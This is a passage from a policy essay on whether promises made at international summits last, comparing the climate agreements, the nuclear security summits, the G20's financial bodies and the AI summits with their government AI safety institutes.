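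The transparency reports have done about as well. The same draft decision records 140 first reports, 112 completed expert reviews and 80 parties going through questioning by other governments. This is respectable for a system that asks nearly two hundred governments to fill in long technical tables, though many reports came late. The second set is due on 31 December 2026.

### What the pledges add up to

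The new pledges have barely changed the outlook for warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts warming in 2100 at 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the 2035 round of pledges. Under current policies, warming would reach 2.7°C, up from an earlier estimate of 2.6°C, mostly because of updated data rather than policy changes. The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C.

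The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) seemed to find more progress a year earlier. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges in full, down from 2.5–2.8°C the year before. But UNEP attributed some of the improvement to changes in its method, and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 to cancel about 0.1°C of it. UNEP's October 2026 report put the figure at 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

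The pledges for 2035 are far too small for the temperature goal. UNEP calculates that they would cut global emissions by 11–15% from the 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The scenario with the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C requires a 45% cut. The UN's synthesis of 154 countries' plans projects a 6% cut by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*). The same 2035 level is a smaller cut in the UN's figures because the UN measures from 2019, and emissions grew between 2019 and 2025.

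These 154 countries produce 71% of global emissions, compared with 69% for the 113 countries that had submitted pledges a year earlier. The 41 additional pledges raised the share so little probably because the United States had dropped out of the count. Reporting and review can do very little about a large emitter that leaves.

The stocktake had a clear chance to influence the pledges. It produced the call to transition away from fossil fuels at Dubai in 2023, but only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for that transition, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had strengthened their 2030 targets.

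Defenders of the Paris system compare today's projections with those from before 2015. The draft decision at Antalya included the claim that the agreement "is working", because some of the earlier projections had pointed to more than 4°C of warming and full implementation of national plans would now lead to about 2.6°C. Projected warming has fallen, but it is much harder to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years, and some of the early projections were probably too high. The agreement may also have helped lower those prices by signalling to investors where policy was going. I don't see a way to separate these effects with the evidence available, but Climate Action Tracker's judgement that collective action has stalled for five years suggests the cycle is no longer adding much.

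More encouragingly for durability, the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 97% of the parties covered described the laws and policies that support their new pledges. A target in a national law can survive a change of government more easily than one in a UN registry.

### Experiments on review and shaming

Under the climate pledges, countries submit documents but emissions barely change, and a similar pattern appears in the laboratory. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in a game with real money, described in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players in a group could pay into a common fund to avert a loss that would hurt all of them. They proposed a target for the group, then each pledged an amount, and then each decided how much to pay. In some groups, the players also reviewed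 one another's behaviour.

Review led the players to propose higher group targets and pledge more, but it had very little effect on what they paid, so the gap between pledges and payments grew. Players can win approval at no cost by raising a pledge, but they have to make payments with their own money.

Unlike governments, the players in the laboratory had no voters, courts or campaign groups at home, and the game lasted a single session. The experiment therefore leaves out the main way defenders expect the Paris Agreement to work, which is that a bad review embarrasses a government in front of its own public.

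The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested whether foreign criticism increases public support for keeping international commitments. They ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans and published the results in 2022 as *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. Some respondents read that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its climate commitments and others did not. Criticism made people more supportive of keeping the commitments. The effect was largest when the government had done part of what it promised, and smaller when it had done nothing. A partly compliant government could also reduce the effect of the criticism by defending itself. Democrats responded more than Republicans did, and it made no significant difference whether the critics were allies.

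So shaming has some effect, but it works least well on the leaders most likely to abandon a commitment. A Republican president who wants to leave the Paris Agreement has the voters who are least bothered by foreign criticism, and Donald Trump has taken the United States out twice. Support in a survey is also a weak guide to how people vote, since few choose a president because of a missed emissions target.

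Criticism can even help the government it is meant to embarrass. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that American pressure over human rights could make Chinese citizens think better of conditions in their own country. The United States and China are rivals and have most of the leading AI developers between them. An American complaint that China had broken a summit promise on AI, or the reverse, might do the accused government no harm at home.

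### Progress reports at the nuclear summits

No treaty required participants in the nuclear summits to report, and at first they refused a common format. At a meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010, some sherpas proposed a matrix in which every state would record its progress on the same points. Others resisted strongly, and according to Cann the group settled for a general agreement to report, with no set format. States objected to having to account for promises that were not binding, and many officials believed that nuclear security depended on secrecy.

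Even so, more than 90% of the participants published national progress reports at the 2012 summit, and again in 2014. According to Cann and colleagues, Egypt was the only state that filed nothing in either year, but it appeared in the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), a digest of that year's reports. Before these reports, most states had said little about nuclear security beyond a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA or a submission to a UN committee. The new reports often ran to several pages, and many grew longer and more precise between 2012 and 2014.

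In the reports, governments disclosed some information they had not usually made public. In 2014 Russia wrote that it protected all its nuclear material at or above the level the IAEA recommends, and the United States added a section on its military material. China wrote that it was "positively considering" a review by IAEA experts, and by the 2016 summit it had invited one. Choubey, in *From Sprint to Marathon*, counted eight countries that announced such a review at the 2014 summit and 16 that described one they had already received. Researchers could also draw on the reports, as the Arms Control Association and Partnership for Global Security's *Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2013) did for its account of what states had done.

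Nobody could learn from the reports whether a country's material was safe. Governments chose their own topics, so they could write at length about a training centre and leave out their weakest site. The White House digest has the same problem. It records that over 40 countries had worked on training or exercises, over 30 had updated laws or regulations and 17 had helped to remove or reduce nuclear material. A country missing from one of these totals may have done nothing, or may just not have mentioned it. The totals also measure only activity, so hosting a workshop and shipping out the last of a country's uranium each count as one mention.

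The lack of a template mattered most for the summits' four-year goal of securing all vulnerable material. Cann warned in 2012 that without official tracking, states would struggle to show credibly that they had met it. In 2014 governments declared the goal a success. They had never agreed on a list of vulnerable sites or a standard for calling one secure, so no outsider could confirm or refute the claim.

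Cann gives an example of governments leaving this until the end. In 2002 the G8 countries launched a partnership against weapons of mass destruction and promised to spend $20 billion over ten years. Members published so little about where the money went that the experts assessing the partnership limited themselves to representative cases. The leaders still extended it.

Peer review went further than the reports, since IAEA experts visited at least one facility, though the host country chose which one. Finland's president complained that a review was not fully used without a follow-up mission to see what had changed. The Netherlands had the best practice. It had every facility reviewed, published the findings without sensitive site details, and listed in its progress report the experts' recommendations and what it had done about them. A government could do the same with an AI testing programme.

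The template came back at the last Nuclear Security Summit in 2016, when 17 states, including Britain, Japan and the United States, offered it again. Their *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* now presented it as a way to reduce paperwork, because one form could serve for the reports that states already owed under a treaty and a UN Security Council resolution. That was much easier to argue for than asking states to expose themselves to comparison. China, India and Pakistan did not join, and no further summit was planned where leaders would have to present a completed form. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) listed the progress reports among the innovations likely to endure. That was probably too hopeful, since the custom of bringing new pledges did not survive the move to IAEA conferences.

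### The G20's Mutual Assessment Process

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed to submit their economic plans to one another through the Mutual Assessment Process. This was more ambitious than either reports or templates, and it worked for a few years. Each government sent in its policies and forecasts for the next few years. IMF staff combined them and checked whether they were consistent with one another, and leaders then decided what to change.

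Combining the national plans was useful because plans that are sensible individually can be impossible together, which no single national report can reveal. For example, governments cannot all grow by exporting more than they import, since one country's trade surplus is another's deficit. The IMF and its partners also estimated what members would gain by adjusting jointly. At Toronto in June 2010, leaders cited a gain of up to $4 trillion in world output.

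Countries objected when the assessment came close to naming who should adjust. In October 2010 the United States suggested a limit on trade surpluses and deficits, reportedly 4% of national output. Germany and China, both with large surpluses, opposed it. In 2011 finance ministers agreed on indicators for deciding which countries needed a closer look, after China had resisted including exchange rates and currency reserves. The screening selected seven members for study: Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Leaders received the studies at Cannes that November, when the euro crisis took up most of their attention.

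The process then moved from imbalances to growth, a less divisive subject. At Brisbane in 2014, members promised plans that would together raise their output 2% above its expected path by 2018. The IMF and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, monitored the plans. A year later, the measures members had carried out amounted to a little over a third of the goal. Because the target was collective, like the one in the methane pledge, no member could be blamed for the remainder.

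No summit formally ended the Mutual Assessment Process. A working group of finance officials still meets under the same framework, and the IMF still writes a regular report on G20 growth, but leaders have mostly stopped using it to negotiate joint plans. China objected to this year's finance text on global imbalances, and the argument over them is roughly where it was in 2010.

A body with its own economists gave the Mutual Assessment Process better information than the nuclear reports had. That made no difference once large members disliked the conclusion, but the process did leave finance ministries with a habit of shared analysis. Financial regulators have gone further, with standing peer reviews that depend much less on leaders.

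The G20 also applied peer review to its promise to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. China and the United States published the first reviews in 2016, followed by Germany and Mexico. Each review began from a list the country had drawn up itself, so a government could leave out a measure by not calling it a subsidy. The reviews were voluntary, and only a few members went through one.

### Tracking promises from the AI summits

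No host of an AI summit appears to have published an official report on whether governments kept the promises made at earlier summits. The series has a next meeting, its only element in common with the Paris cycle, but no self-reports, no reporting template and no review of what governments have done.

The international scientific report on AI safety, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, assesses what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It doesn't examine which governments have acted, although it is sometimes taken for a review of this kind. Its regular publication is one of the better-kept promises of the series. It resembles the reports of the UN's climate scientists, which the parties to the climate agreements need in addition to a stocktake.

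Companies face somewhat more scrutiny than governments. Outside groups compare companies' safety frameworks, and since 2025 the OECD has collected AI developers' answers to a common questionnaire, the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. There is no equivalent questionnaire for the governments that signed the summit declarations.

The non-profit Partnership on AI has offered to fill part of this gap. After the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments, so that by the 2027 Geneva summit people could say what each summit had agreed and how far governments had got. In *Building Momentum*, it also promised regular calls for its partners to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place to discuss the results. It did not say how it would decide whether a commitment had been kept.

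Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016. These ties give it contacts that a university group might lack, but they also make it an awkward judge of promises that affect its founders. This would be less of a problem if it tracked governments' promises. Still, a tracker needs a published method, and preferably two people who score each promise separately, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

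Most of the promises are also too vague for any tracker to check, because few name a government that must act or a deadline. The easiest to check would have been the Seoul ministers' abandoned plan for proposals on risk thresholds, which had a subject, a date and a list of countries behind it. If each of the 27 countries had been required to answer a page of questions, at least one would have had to explain in writing why the proposals never appeared.

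Reconstructing what happened gets harder with each summit, as ministers leave and officials change jobs. At the Geneva summit in June 2027, the oldest promises, made at Bletchley, will be three and a half years old, still recent enough for most of the people who made them to remember what they meant.

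## Handing the work to permanent bodies

The officials who remember a summit promise eventually retire or change jobs, and someone else has to carry it out. Governments can leave it to the next summit, where the host may not put it on the programme, or give it to an organisation with staff, a budget and a formal mandate.

If ten governments promise to share the results of their AI tests and rely on the next summit to follow up, an official in each capital has to remember the promise and want to raise it. If they instead pay for an office with five staff, someone's job is to ask for the results every quarter and chase any government that stops sending them. Governments hesitate to set up such an office partly because it costs money even in years when no leader is interested.

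The nuclear security summits show what can happen when governments name a successor without giving it much to work with.

### What the nuclear summits left behind

At the last nuclear security summit, in Washington in 2016, the participants adopted action plans for five bodies they hoped would lead the work from then on: the IAEA, the UN, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the G7's Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. But the summit countries were only some of each body's members, so they could not use the plans to direct its work. *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, a paper by Roth and Bunn for an IAEA conference in February 2020, describes the plans as recording only what the summit countries would support as members.

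Most of what the plans supported was already under way. Several points in the IAEA plan committed countries only to "advocate" that the agency continue existing work. Some IAEA members that had not been invited to the summits also didn't want summit decisions to drive the agency's programme. The agency's nuclear security division spent €38 million a year at the end of the summits, then €28 million in 2017–18 and €24 million in 2018–19. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that summit pledges consistently increased the division's funding. That is consistent with the later decline if the journal is describing the summit years, but in that case the money depended on the summits.

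Interpol did more with its plan, probably because its staff already wanted to do most of it. They used the plan as a road map and as proof of high-level backing. The Global Initiative did worse. It had 89 members when it paused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania then set up a replacement, but Russia, China and India are not members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026).

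The participants also created the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials would continue the sherpas' work. The IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016) contains its founding principles. Forty countries, Interpol and the UN agreed to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference. Their tasks included assessing whether countries had kept their summit commitments, and they could recommend another summit. The principles contain nothing about staff or a budget. One country at a time acted as convener, starting with Canada, so the group depended on a new volunteer each time.

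Tobey expected the Contact Group to last. Roth (2024), in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*, writes that by 2020 it was floundering as it looked for new leadership. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, writes that the group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic. India had promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction but never did.

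### INFCIRC/869

The most demanding gift basket, on carrying out the IAEA's security recommendations, seemed more likely to last. In October 2014 the Netherlands, on behalf of 35 countries, asked the IAEA to send the text to all its members. The agency did so as information circular INFCIRC/869, and any member could then sign up.

NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* sets out the four commitments. A signatory accepts the IAEA's basic principles of nuclear security, meets the intent of its more detailed recommendations, and makes sure the people in charge of security are competent. It also assesses its own security, hosts periodic peer reviews, and acts on the results. Another 14 actions are optional.

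Jordan joined in November 2015, China and India in mid-2016, and Switzerland in February 2020, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) and later notices. None of the four had signed in 2014, so moving the text to the IAEA widened its membership as intended.

But the move did not make anyone responsible for the commitments. The IAEA circulates such letters when its members ask, and doing so doesn't oblige its staff to check what the signatories do. In its guide, NTI suggested that countries publish their own laws, training rules and review findings as evidence. Roth lists INFCIRC/869 among the commitments that "have faded". At the agency's 2024 conference, Japan was the only country with weapons-usable material that had a peer review scheduled, although many of the others had promised to host reviews periodically.

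A few of the other baskets that became circulars are still active, and each has a country that runs it. Neakrase names Belgium and the United States for insider threats, Britain for transport and Norway for highly enriched uranium. Most of the rest have stagnated. A lead country seems to be a workable substitute for a permanent body as long as its ministry stays interested.

### The conferences in Vienna

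The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security came closest to replacing the summits. Roth gives the number of ministers at the first three, and the IAEA's *Co-Presidents' Report* (2024) gives the number at the fourth.

| Conference | Ministers | Agreed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34 | Yes |
| 2016 | 47 | Yes |
| 2020 | 53 | Yes |
| 2024 | 17, plus 21 vice-ministers | No |

The earlier figures may include some vice-ministers, but attendance at that level fell in 2024 even if they do.

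The format was weaker than a summit even when ministers came. Roth and Bunn write that ministers at the 2016 IAEA meeting read out five-minute statements with no real discussion and issued a weaker declaration than in 2013. Several participants told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the meeting was less successful than the summits (Davenport 2017, *IAEA Hosts Nuclear Security Meeting*).

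The 2024 conference was the first to end without a ministerial declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to wording that promoted gender diversity. Australia and Kazakhstan, the co-presidents, instead issued their own statement, which more than 70 countries supported. It was the first such statement to emphasise that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities could compromise nuclear security. Roth thinks a stronger text may be worth the loss of consensus.

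Only one government blocked the declaration, so its absence is poor evidence that governments had stopped caring about nuclear security. The fall in the number of ministers is better evidence. So is the small number of new group commitments, although two joint statements on nuclear energy each attracted at least 25 countries.

### What the NTI index measures

NTI's index of national nuclear security, published since 2012, is the main source for claims that progress slowed after the summits. NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) explains how the research company Economist Impact builds the index. It has three rankings: the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, countries with less or none, and countries with nuclear facilities that saboteurs might attack.

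Researchers answer 74 questions about each of the 22 countries, such as whether national rules require nuclear sites to be protected against cyberattacks. Most are yes-or-no questions, so that another team would probably give the same answers. The researchers combine the answers into 21 indicators and then five categories, each scored from 0 to 100. An expert panel sets the weights, and the weighted sum is the country's score. When the questions change, the researchers rescore earlier editions so that the years are comparable.

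The index mostly measures rules on paper. The researchers can't inspect sites, and a country that keeps its regulations secret may get a zero or a score estimated from something else, such as how advanced its armed forces are. One of the five categories, the "risk environment", covers political instability, corruption and armed groups. If this category had a weight of 15%, a country whose score in it fell by 10 points because its politics deteriorated would lose 1.5 points overall, even if it had changed nothing at its nuclear sites.

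Scores on the NTI index improved substantially from 2012 to 2018. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reported that fewer countries had improved since 2018 and that the average improvement was smaller. In the 2023 edition, the median score of the countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI. Eight of these countries, including Britain, France, India and Russia, had increased their stocks.

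The newest edition (NTI 2026), published in September, describes a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable material. The American score fell further than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence. In Russia, the main causes were suspended cooperation and the production of more material. But NTI found 12 countries that were improving their own security and helping others.

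### Did the end of the summits cause the decline?

Holgate wrote that the slowdown suggested attention had waned without the "driving force" of the summits. As one of their organisers, she had reasons to believe this. The dates support her view of the slowdown in the 2020 edition, which covered roughly the two years after 2018. The pandemic can therefore explain little of that slowdown, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine none of it.

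The slowdown has other explanations, though. American and Russian cooperation had been collapsing since 2014, and the US president who took office in 2017 was less interested in nuclear security. Countries had also already taken many of the easier steps. Neakrase reports that only two have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016, but most of those that could do so most easily had finished by then.

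The fall in 2023 is harder to connect to the summits. The risk environment got worse in 12 of the 22 countries, compared with five in the 2020 edition, so part of the fall reflects political instability. Eleven countries also did less to reassure others about their security, but the pandemic had halted the IAEA's peer reviews, one of the main ways to do that. In the 2026 edition, the biggest fall came from domestic American politics. The American government would probably have weakened its own regulator even if there had been another summit.

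Progress also continued where the summits had less influence. NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of Global South countries without weapons-usable material rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023. Many of these countries had never attended a summit.

Removals of nuclear material also continued, but more slowly. *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the US deputy energy secretary told the 2024 conference his country had helped dispose of 160 kilograms of weapons-usable material abroad since 2020. That is about 40 kilograms a year, whereas countries recovered or eliminated roughly 260 kilograms a year while the summits were running. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but the difference is large.

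Overall, the end of the summits probably explains part of the slowdown and much less of the later reversal.

### The treaty that kept working

The amended treaty on protecting nuclear material has done better than the other successors. According to Holgate, ratifications of the amendment rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016. The amendment entered into force in May 2016, just after the last summit, and had 123 parties by early 2020.

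More than 100 countries took part in the first review of the amended treaty in 2022, according to *Commentary on the 2023 NTI Index from Ernest J. Moniz* (Moniz, 2023). Moniz is a former US energy secretary who helps lead NTI. The parties agreed on an outcome by consensus weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a majority asked the IAEA to hold another review, which is due in 2027. A single country could block the 2024 declaration but not the 2027 review.

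The treaty still has gaps. It does not cover most military material, and forty-seven countries in the 2026 index had not ratified the amendment. In 2020, Roth and Bunn found the United States, among others, reluctant to support regular reviews. But the treaty binds its parties whether or not their leaders meet, and the summits helped bring it into force, so it is probably a more durable legacy than the five action plans.

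### The Financial Stability Board

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 rebuilt one existing body and widened the membership of another, rather than asking such bodies to consider its wishes. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small group that the G7 had set up in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). All G20 members joined, so the body following up on the promises had nearly the same members as the group making them.

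The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international organisations. Its secretariat of a few dozen people is in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, which pays most of the FSB's costs. Since 2013 the FSB has been an association under Swiss law. Its members promise to carry out international financial standards and to undergo peer reviews, but its charter creates no legal obligations.

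The board coordinates the work, and more specialised bodies write many of the rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bankers founded in 1974, writes those for bank capital. Its members agreed on Basel III, the main set of post-crisis bank rules, in 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Seoul that November.

Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Basel III raised the minimum for the best kind, common equity, from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It also added a 2.5% buffer, and a bank that dips into it must limit dividends and bonuses. A bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets used to need $20 billion of common equity and now needs $70 billion to avoid those limits, and the largest banks need more.

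This was a demanding promise, since banks in most member countries lobbied against it. But investors also wanted safer banks after 2008, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

The job of keeping the promise then passed to national regulators, who wrote the rules into domestic law, and to supervisors who already worked with banks every day, who applied the rules. Common equity at large international banks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% ten years later, when few of the leaders who had endorsed Basel III were still in office.

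### How fully governments adopted the rules

The Basel Committee began checking its members' rules in 2012. Teams of experts from other countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel standard line by line and publish a grade, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Some governments, including those of Switzerland and China, amended their rules during the review. This review is stronger than the one under the Paris Agreement because the reviewers compare every member's rules with the same text.

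The grades still could not force a large member to change. In December 2014 the committee judged the United States "largely compliant" on capital and the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because of the EU's lighter treatment of loans to small businesses and its exemption for some derivatives. The EU kept both provisions.

Governments have been slower to apply the last part of Basel III, which they agreed in December 2017. Among other things, it limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own estimates of risk. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic.

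| Member | What it did with the 2017 rules |
|---|---|
| Australia | Applied most of them from January 2023 |
| Canada | Applied them from 2023, then in 2025 stopped tightening the limit on banks' own estimates |
| EU | Applied most from January 2025, but postponed the rules on trading to 2027 |
| Britain | Postponed the start to January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed rules in 2023 and never adopted that version |

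In July 2023, US regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor outlined a version that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 9%. The administration changed before regulators finished the rule.

Some governments are now loosening rules already in force. In November 2025 American regulators eased a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow. The next month the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' overall capital needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Each government that delayed cited the others, because no regulator wants its banks to face stricter rules than their competitors do.

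Permanent bodies did not stop governments from retreating when the political mood changed, but they made the retreat slower and easier to see. An American regulator who wants to weaken a capital rule generally has to publish a proposal, estimate its effects and invite comments, whereas the Nuclear Security Contact Group could stop meeting without anyone having to propose it. Banks still hold far more capital than in 2008.

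The comparison favors the G20 in some ways, because banking already had supervisors in every member country and a committee that had been writing standards since 1974. A banking crisis had also just cost governments enormous sums. Nuclear security has had no comparable disaster, and governments keep much of the relevant information secret.

### Government AI safety institutes

The AI summits have produced bodies with staff and money, but most have little legal basis. Around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain announced the first AI safety institute and the United States announced its own. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU promised to build up such bodies and connect them.

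Britain has the largest AI safety institute. It grew out of a government task force that started with £100 million, and has received about £66 million a year since. Its staff test advanced models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study how to keep AI systems under control. It is part of the science and technology ministry. No act of Parliament established it, and companies let it test their models voluntarily.

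The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the UK's AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. Its work on the dangerous abilities of AI models mostly continued.

The American institute started much smaller, with $10 million in 2024, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its position looked weak in early 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI and the institute's director left. But in June 2025 the Commerce Department kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mandate moved towards national security, including the assessment of foreign AI systems, although the commerce secretary complained that earlier censorship and regulation had come "under the guise of national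 security". The center still tests models under voluntary agreements, and it made the May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute. The president whose government had hosted the Seoul summit was removed from office the following spring, and the opposition won the election that June, but the institute survived. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute, which gives the institute a firmer legal basis than its British and American counterparts.

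| Body | Where it sits | Basis | New governing party since it was founded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Science and technology ministry | Government decision | Yes, 2024 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (United States) | National standards institute | Government decision | Yes, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | State research institute | AI Basic Act | Yes, 2025 |
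| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | Industry ministry | Government decision | No |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | State technology agency | Government decision | No |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | AI Act | Does not apply |

In November 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. France set up a national institute in early 2025 by linking existing agencies, without creating a new legal body. Australia also signed the Seoul text but did not announce an institute until November 2025.

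All three institutes that faced a change of governing party survived it, which most people would not have predicted in early 2025. They survived partly by changing to suit the new government. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, as the summits had from their titles. An incoming minister has a reason to redirect a body with a budget and useful skills instead of closing it, but the redirected body may no longer fulfil the original promise.

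The EU's AI Office is the most secure of the three AI bodies because the AI Act gives it tasks that only new legislation can take away. It can also demand information from developers, which the British and American bodies cannot.

### The network of institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the plan for the network in Seoul but were not founding members, and Kenya joined without having signed.

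The members have mainly worked on common methods for testing models. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. This technical work is modest, but governments need it to compare their findings and agree on risk thresholds.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the group's work accurately and probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

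Like the Nuclear Security Contact Group, the network has no treaty or budget of its own and relies on a volunteer country to organise it. Its prospects are better because its members are offices whose staff do this work all year and can use one another's methods, whereas the Contact Group's members were diplomats and officials with other duties. The network would still struggle if the British or American institute lost interest, since they do much of the technical work.

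### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments supported a single report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which has since become a series. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

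Successive British governments have paid for the secretariat inside the AI Security Institute, so the International AI Safety Report has outlasted the prime minister who started it and the summits' original focus on safety. But no treaty or charter requires another edition, and no other government would have to take over if Britain stopped paying. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to endorse the second. The scientists could publish it anyway because the text did not need consensus.

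The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The panel's task is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year. It has the permanent mandate that the International AI Safety Report lacks, but not the support of the United States, which has most of the leading developers and voted against the appointments.

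## Whether design choices cause lasting results

Promises that governments assigned to permanent bodies have generally lasted better than those they left to volunteers. But the permanent bodies may not be the reason, because governments may fund them only when they already intend to keep the promise.

For any design choice, the governments that accept it may already be more willing to keep their promises, so better compliance doesn't show that the design works. Suppose ten keen governments accept outside reviews and keep 90% of their promises, while ten indifferent ones refuse reviews and keep 50%. Reviews would seem to add 40 percentage points even if they had no effect.

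Comparing the four series can't show whether design choices cause lasting results. There have been four nuclear summits, four AI summits, 20 regular G20 leaders' summits and 31 climate conferences, but meetings in one series share most of their design, so this is closer to four cases than to 59. The series also differ in subject, decade and membership, and any of these could explain why one did better than another.

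In 2005, political scientists debated whether accepting an IMF rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade changed how countries behaved. Countries that accepted the rule mostly kept it. Jana von Stein argued that these countries already differed from those that refused, so signing mainly screened out the unwilling. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins objected to the strong assumptions in her method and replied that signing also constrained governments, according to PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*.

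That argument was possible because some countries had not signed. Every G20 member accepts every promise, so researchers can only compare one promise with another. They can't observe what the same governments would have done without a summit.

### What goes with compliance at the G7 and G20

The Toronto research groups have the largest collection of scored promises. In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 scores for 277 promises made between 2008 and 2018. They used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and controlled for the year and each member's economy. Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, repeated the analysis with 7,940 G20 scores and 5,994 G7 scores up to 2021.

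The 2024 article gives effects as percentages, such as +55% for a ministerial meeting held before the summit, which are almost certainly changes in odds. Members fully keep 54% of G20 promises, so the odds are about 1.17 to 1. Raising those odds by 55% gives 1.82 to 1, or a 65% chance. The last column of the table applies each effect to the 54% average in this way.

| Feature of a G20 promise | Change in average score, 2008–2018 | Chance of full compliance, starting from 54%, 2008–2021 |
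|---|---|---|
| Ministers met on the subject | +4 points | 65% (meeting before the summit) |
| Strongly binding words, such as "pledge" | +12 points | 62% |
| Specific date | −15 points | 41% |
| Period of several years | Not tested | 43% |
| Sum of money | Not tested | 35% |

**Deadlines.** The result for dates weakens the case for more precise promises and conflicts with earlier work on the G8 (the G7 when Russia was a member). Kirton (2006), in *Explaining Compliance with G8 Finance Commitments*, found that a specific timetable raised compliance. The length of the deadline may account for some of the conflict. In a study of 30 G8 health promises, a one-year timetable raised compliance, while a follow-up with five more promises found that a timetable of several years lowered it. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, report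 that deadlines of six months or less were associated with higher compliance on G20 climate promises.

The lower scores for promises with deadlines probably also reflect how they are scored. Analysts assess a promise about a year after the summit, when a government with five years to act may have only work in progress to show. A deadline also makes failure easier to prove, whereas almost any activity can satisfy a promise to "support" something. A promise may therefore score lower because it is more precise, and Kirton and Rapson accept that leaders may want deadlines anyway.

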